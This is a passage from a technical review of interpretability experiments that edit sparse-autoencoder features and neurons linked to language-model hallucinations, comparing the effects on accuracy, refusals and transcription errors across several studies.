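Summaries need a similar check, because an edit could lower the hallucination score by making Gemma leave out names and figures. Researchers can count how many of the article's main facts each summary retains, score both versions with a second automatic judge, and have people compare a sample without knowing which version came from the edited model. The improvement is real if the edited summaries contain fewer invented details and as many correct facts. If the number of correct facts also falls, telling Gemma to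 write less might have had the same effect.

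## What intervention tests of error-predicting features have found

Several groups have edited features or neurons that predict a model's mistakes. The edits usually change the model's behaviour, but only some turn wrong answers into right ones.

### Eight sets of multiple-choice questions

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which remove the need to judge free text and allow researchers to measure small effects. If $y$ is the correct letter and $w$ is the wrong letter with the highest logit, the margin is

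$$m = g(y) - g(w),$$

where $g$ is a letter's logit. The model is right when the margin is positive. An edit that raises the margin from −0.3 to −0.1 has moved the model towards the right answer, even though the answer is still wrong.

The researchers tested Gemma 3 models with one and four billion parameters on eight datasets covering topics including common sense, school science, medicine and fact-checking. Each question appeared in three layouts and four answer orders. They used about 80 per cent of the questions to choose features and the rest to test the interventions.

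Features on the last token of the prompt predicted wrong answers with a mean AUC of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.662 for features on the answer options and 0.569 for features on the question. The features predicted the models' uncertainty better than they predicted the margin, with a median $R^2$ of 0.285 against 0.117. Much of what they detected may therefore have been uncertainty, which often accompanies a mistake but doesn't determine which answer the model scores highest.

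### Screens for format and answer order

A feature can also predict errors because it responds to the format of a question. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore scored each feature on four possible explanations for its activity:

- the letter of the correct answer
- the layout of the prompt
- the order of the answers
- the text itself, such as its length, its topic or the similarity of the answers to one another.

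For the letter score, they took versions of one question that had the same layout but different answer orders, and subtracted the feature's average over those versions. They then calculated how much of the remaining variation the correct letter explained:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar A_c - \bar A)^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)^2},$$

where $A_i$ is the adjusted activation on prompt $i$, and $\bar A_c$ is its average over the $n_c$ prompts whose correct letter is $c$. A feature that becomes active whenever the right answer moves to A gets a high score, since the question hasn't changed.

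The researchers converted each score to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, and called the highest of a feature's four percentiles its artifact risk. A feature was eligible only if its percentile did not exceed 0.80 in any setting that contributed to its ranking. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 met this and the other requirements. The researchers took the 300 with the strongest evidence and used direct logit attribution to choose 55 for intervention. Of these 55, 26 still had a label marking a possible artifact or a semantic pattern.

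Because the scale is relative, some features will exceed the threshold in any dataset. If the four percentiles were independent, $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59 per cent, of features would exceed 0.80 on at least one of them in a given setting, even if none depended much on format. A high artifact risk is a reason to suspect that a feature tracks the format, but it isn't proof.

### Small shifts without a stable direction

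The researchers edited one feature at a time on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They set the feature to zero, set it to its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They made the same edits to randomly chosen active features. The correction rates below are percentages of the edits made when the model's original answer was wrong.

| Edited tokens | Margin shift, selected | Margin shift, random | Corrections, selected | Corrections, random |
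|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 0.187 | 0.146 | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Last prompt token | 0.154 | 0.237 | 0.159% | 0.347% |

On the question and options, the selected features did better than random features on both measures, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two differences exclude zero. At the last token, where prediction had been more accurate, the selected features moved the margin less than random features did.

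The advantage in corrections rests on 35 successful edits to the selected features and 8 to the random ones. The same feature and prompt can be counted up to five times, once for each kind of edit. Counting each combination once leaves 14 corrections for the selected features and 8 for the random ones, or about 0.38 and 0.29 per cent of the initially wrong combinations. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. Edits to the selected features also turned right answers into wrong ones 36 times, so they did not improve accuracy overall.

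The larger margin shift is also uncertain. Adjusting for the size of the edit, the original margin, the feature's activation frequency and other factors reduced the difference from 0.041 to 0.021, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.048. For the options alone, the difference was 0.049 and its interval still excluded zero.

The average effect rose from 0.164 for edits of one standard deviation to 0.268 for edits of four, but the shift grew at every step in only 51.8 per cent of feature-prompt pairs. When the layout or the answer order changed, the direction of the effect was no more consistent for the selected features than for the random ones. A feature that caused errors in general should shift the model's output in the same direction when the same answers appear in a different order.

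### HalluSAE and its audit

Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared their features with those from an existing method. Chen, Fan and colleagues (*HalluSAE*, 2026) describe hallucination as a phase transition in which a model's internal state leaves a region associated with factual answers. They measure this departure with an "energy", $E = \lVert z - \mu \rVert^2$, where $z$ contains the feature activations and $\mu$ is their average over factual samples. They then look for layers of Gemma-2-9B where the energy of hallucinated samples rises fastest above that of factual ones.

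In those layers, they use direct logit attribution to rank each feature by how far it favours the wrong token over the correct one,

$$C_i = z_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}}),$$

and fit an L1 probe to the top 100. They call these features "mechanistically responsible" for moving outputs away from the facts, and they call the final stage causal detection. However, none of the three stages edits a feature.

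The energy also depends on the scale of the activations. If all of a layer's feature activations doubled, the energy gap between hallucinated and factual samples would quadruple, but the samples would be no easier to tell apart. Activation vectors in the residual stream usually get longer in later layers, which could produce some of the apparent transition.

For their comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied the feature selection to the Gemma 3 layers they were already studying, without the search for transition layers. The resulting probes had a mean AUC of 0.775, only slightly better than the 0.761 for probes fitted to randomly chosen active features.

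Of the 711 features with a nonzero coefficient, 679 (95.5 per cent) exceeded the artifact threshold in every setting where the probe used them. Chance is unlikely to explain such a high share, but how often the features are active may explain part of it. The median HalluSAE feature was active in 58 per cent of prompts, compared with about 0.13 per cent for the selected features. If a feature is either on or off, its correlation with a normally distributed quantity can reach 0.79 when it is active in 58 per cent of prompts, but only 0.12 when it is active in 0.13 per cent. A screen based on correlations with text length will therefore tend to reject common features and pass rare ones.

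Editing the HalluSAE features shifted the margin by 1.76 on average, about eleven times as much as editing the selected features at the same token. A larger shift is expected because the ranking favours features whose directions point towards or away from particular answer letters. Yet the edits corrected only 0.33 per cent of wrong answers, a rate similar to that for random features. The 3,650 edits produced 5 corrections and 9 new errors. These features influence the choice of letter, but changing them doesn't reliably favour the right one.

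### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied why models hallucinate and found autoencoder features that distinguish entities a model knows about from those it doesn't. Steering these features changed whether the model refused to answer, and features found in a base model also affected its chat version.

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a mechanism in which the model declines to answer by default and features for known entities suppress that refusal. On this account, a hallucination could occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the information to answer correctly.

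Activating the known-entity features should make refusals less common, which is a clearer prediction than a ranking of probe coefficients gives. But fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more accurate answers, and a model can avoid hallucinating entirely by refusing every question.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a model trained for reasoning. The best one, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814. A probe on the whole activation vector at the next layer reached 0.887, but Vicentino treats the two results as statistically indistinguishable and concludes that the feature is useful for interpretation rather than for better classification.

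Steering that feature alone had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. This shows that a feature can separate known from unknown entities without controlling refusals. It doesn't refute the earlier findings, which came from a different model and autoencoder.

Vicentino then ablated 200 features together, about 0.3 per cent of the dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations from the results for random sets of 200, which could easily have been mistaken for a success, but the ablation had made the model confabulate more. When Claude judged the answers about known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62 to 77 per cent and correct ones had fallen from 8 per cent to zero, so the share that were neither must have fallen from 30 to 23 per cent.

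A comparison with random features can therefore show that the selected features have a distinctive effect without showing that it is the intended one. Vicentino found out whether it was by checking the model's answers.

### Recovering facts after fine-tuning

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) induced hallucinations by fine-tuning three language models on questions and answers. They varied the share of facts that the original model had not known, from zero to 100 per cent in seven steps. The more unknown facts a model trained on, the worse it answered other questions. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination because the models had not been trained to decline to answer.

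The study looked for features in the middle layer whose average activation rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. A feature had to pass two statistical tests for a trend and rank among the 1,000 largest changes in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples. This left 160 to 713 features for each direction of change.

The next step was itself an intervention. The researchers steered each of these features in the models trained only on unknown facts, kept the 40 that improved accuracy most, and searched for the best strength for each. The table shows the best single feature for each model:

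| Model | Accuracy after known facts | Accuracy after unknown facts | With best feature steered | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% | 38% |

The researchers also steered the top features on held-out test questions, to check that the gain didn't come merely from choosing the best of several hundred features. Accuracy rose by an average of 21.2 per cent relative to no steering, compared with 23.0 per cent on the original questions. As controls, they steered features that had shown no trend. This mostly lowered accuracy, so pushing the activations in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the improvement.

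The model trained on known facts also got between 72 and 87 per cent of the recovered answers right. Dimakopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge was still in the model but had become harder to reach. Some of this overlap may have a simpler explanation. The gains were concentrated in questions about countries and capitals, and two of Llama's most effective features respond to places, so steering them might help the model give the right type of answer, such as a country instead of a city. Common answers would then often be correct in both models, even without better access to specific facts.

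A feature's trend also didn't show which way to steer it. Llama's most effective feature had become less active as training included more unknown facts, yet the gain came from lowering it further rather than raising it. The edits were also very large. For this feature, the added vector was 70 per cent as long as a typical activation vector. The best edits pushed activations well beyond their levels in the model trained on known facts, so they did not simply reverse the change that training had made.

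The researchers conclude that these directions influence the recovery of knowledge, but not that they are the mechanism of forgetting. This conclusion is fair, and it is still much stronger than one based on the trends alone.

### Hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied individual MLP neurons in six models. They asked each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it contributed by the length of the MLP's whole output, and averaged this ratio over the answer's tokens. They then fitted an L1 probe to these averages and selected the neurons with positive coefficients, typically fewer than one in a thousand.

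Probes using the selected neurons usually beat probes using the same number of random neurons. For Gemma 3 4B, they classified 76.9 per cent of answers to trivia questions correctly, compared with 62.0 per cent for probes using random neurons. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on questions about invented entities, where probes using the selected neurons had an accuracy of 43.1 per cent and those using random neurons 50.6 per cent.

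Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from zero to three and measured whether the models accepted false premises, relied on misleading context, gave up correct answers when challenged, or followed harmful instructions. These behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose, by roughly 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The researchers infer that the neurons promote a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it.

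That is evidence about compliance, but it doesn't show that suppressing the neurons makes ordinary answers more accurate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simple scaling isn't enough for effective control. Cavus and colleagues tested accuracy directly, using neurons they had selected with a similar procedure:

| Model and questions | No edit | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
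|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing the supposed hallucination neurons made both models slightly less accurate. The scoring may explain part of this drop, because the judge that scored answers for neuron selection counted any explicit refusal as wrong. If the same rule applied in this test and suppression made the models less likely to answer, some correct guesses would have become refusals and been marked wrong. Counting the refusals would help to test this.

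Cavus and colleagues report significant effects beyond those of random neurons from the same layers, but their significance test compares suppression with no edit. On the trivia questions, the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more than the random ones. On the biomedical questions, editing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the selected neurons lowered it. These results don't establish that the selected neurons affect accuracy more than random ones do.

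The selection of neurons was also unstable. When the researchers repeated it on resampled data, the neurons shared by two sets made up, on average, between 45 and 69 per cent of all the neurons in either set. Although 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with another neuron, the researchers propose editing such correlated neurons only as a further control for future work.

### Speech recognition and retrieved documents

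Speech recognition systems sometimes hallucinate, transcribing words from recordings that contain no speech. *AudioSAE* (2026) reports that steering 100 features in the Whisper model reduced the rate of these false transcriptions from 37 to 11 per cent on average across three collections of non-speech sounds. The word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent.

Measuring both rates matters, because a system that transcribed nothing would have no false transcriptions. Steering three times as strongly did severely impair recognition. The study compares the method with another steering vector, which helps an engineer choose between them but doesn't show whether these particular 100 features were necessary.

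Researchers can also use features to reduce hallucination without editing the features. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) built a detector for answers that contradict or go beyond the documents supplied to a model. They selected features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is unfaithful. With Llama 2 7B, the detector reached an AUC of 0.841 on one benchmark, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method.

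The detector can output a warning and the suspect passages, which the language model then uses to revise its answer. This requires only that the features predict errors well, whether or not they caused the original mistake.

### Whether the highest-ranked features steer best

A shortlist of predictive features could still be a good place to look for causes, even if its order is unreliable. Dimakopoulos and colleagues tested this by comparing their method with a common alternative, which ranks features by how much their average activation differs between the models trained on known and unknown facts. The two selections overlapped by only 18 to 41 per cent. Most of the alternative's top features that their method had rejected did not improve accuracy, and five of the twelve best features for steering were missing from the alternative's list.

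*SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, a 2025 study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, found that success in steering depends on which features are selected. A poor result with features chosen by one ranking therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has no useful features.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four statistical rankings of features on tasks that included changing a text's sentiment and making it less toxic. Success rose quickly as they steered more features, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random choice from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the original top 100.

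That result alone is weak evidence against the rankings, because 32 mixed sets were tried. If the original set were no better or worse than the others, the best of the 32 would beat it 97 per cent of the time. The share of mixed sets that beat the original and the average result are more informative.

One paper argues that feature splitting spread one concept over several features with similar directions but very different ranks. Its method starts with high-ranked features and adds each one's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, giving less similar neighbours less weight. For one ranking on Llama 2 7B, this raised the success rate for making text less toxic from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent. Many other gains were below two points. Adding neighbours that point the same way also lengthens the steering vector, so some of the improvement may come from stronger steering rather than a better choice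 of features.

Choosing an autoencoder feature by its direction risks picking one that is never active when the feature it matches is present, a risk that a probe mostly avoids. In the artificial network with known features described earlier, Bal counted a feature as recovered if some autoencoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it. In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 of the well-represented features passed, but 2 of the matched autoencoder features were never active when the true feature was present. In a deliberately poor autoencoder, 18 passed, and 3 of those matches had the same problem.

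One of the inactive matches had a cosine of 0.9997. It involved two true features that pointed in opposite directions, for which the autoencoder had learned only one feature. That feature's activation can't be negative, so it responded to one of the two and stayed at zero for the other.

A probe would not select a feature that is always zero, because such a feature can't predict anything. But a researcher who finds a "hallucination direction" and looks up the closest autoencoder feature could end up with one. Checking how often the feature is active on relevant examples would reveal this before any intervention. Bal's audit of a published GPT-2 autoencoder gives only a rough idea of how common the problem is. With a looser matching threshold of 0.5, 7 of 83 concepts had a match, and 1 of the 7 matched features was never active.

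### Differences between the successes and the failures

The successful edits mostly changed a general tendency, such as refusing questions, accepting false premises or transcribing noise. A single edit can change such a tendency in the same way on many inputs. Correcting answers to different questions is harder, because the model may need to move towards answer A on one question and answer C on the next.

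The direct effect on the margin shows why. Adding $\alpha$ times a feature's direction $d$ to the final activation changes the margin by

$$\Delta m = \alpha\, d \cdot (u_y - u_w),$$

ignoring the final normalisation. If every pair of letters is equally likely to occur with either one correct, the average of $u_y - u_w$ is zero, and so is the average of $\Delta m$. A fixed push at the output can correct some answers only by harming others, unless the model favours certain letters. Features at earlier layers can have more flexible effects, but the multiple-choice experiments found no stable direction there either.

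Dimakopoulos and colleagues did correct wrong answers with a fixed push. Fine-tuning had caused all of their models' additional errors, so one change could plausibly undo part of the damage to many answers. They also chose features based on the results of edits, then tested those features on new questions. The best evidence that choosing features this way helps is their comparison with the ranking by average activation, which used the same models, layer and task.

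The studies are also hard to compare because they used different models, autoencoders and edit sizes. The edits in the fine-tuned models were up to 70 per cent of the length of a typical activation vector, whereas Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed single features by amounts closer to their ordinary variation. Edit size, feature selection method and the origin of the errors all varied together, so the published results can't show how much each one matters. Researchers could begin to separate them by applying the edit-based selection method to the multiple-choice questions, testing edits of several strengths, and comparing the results with those for the existing 55 features.

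If unsupported details in summaries come from a general tendency, such as adding more detail than the source provides, suppressing a few features might reduce hallucination across many articles, as it seemed to in the Gemma experiment.
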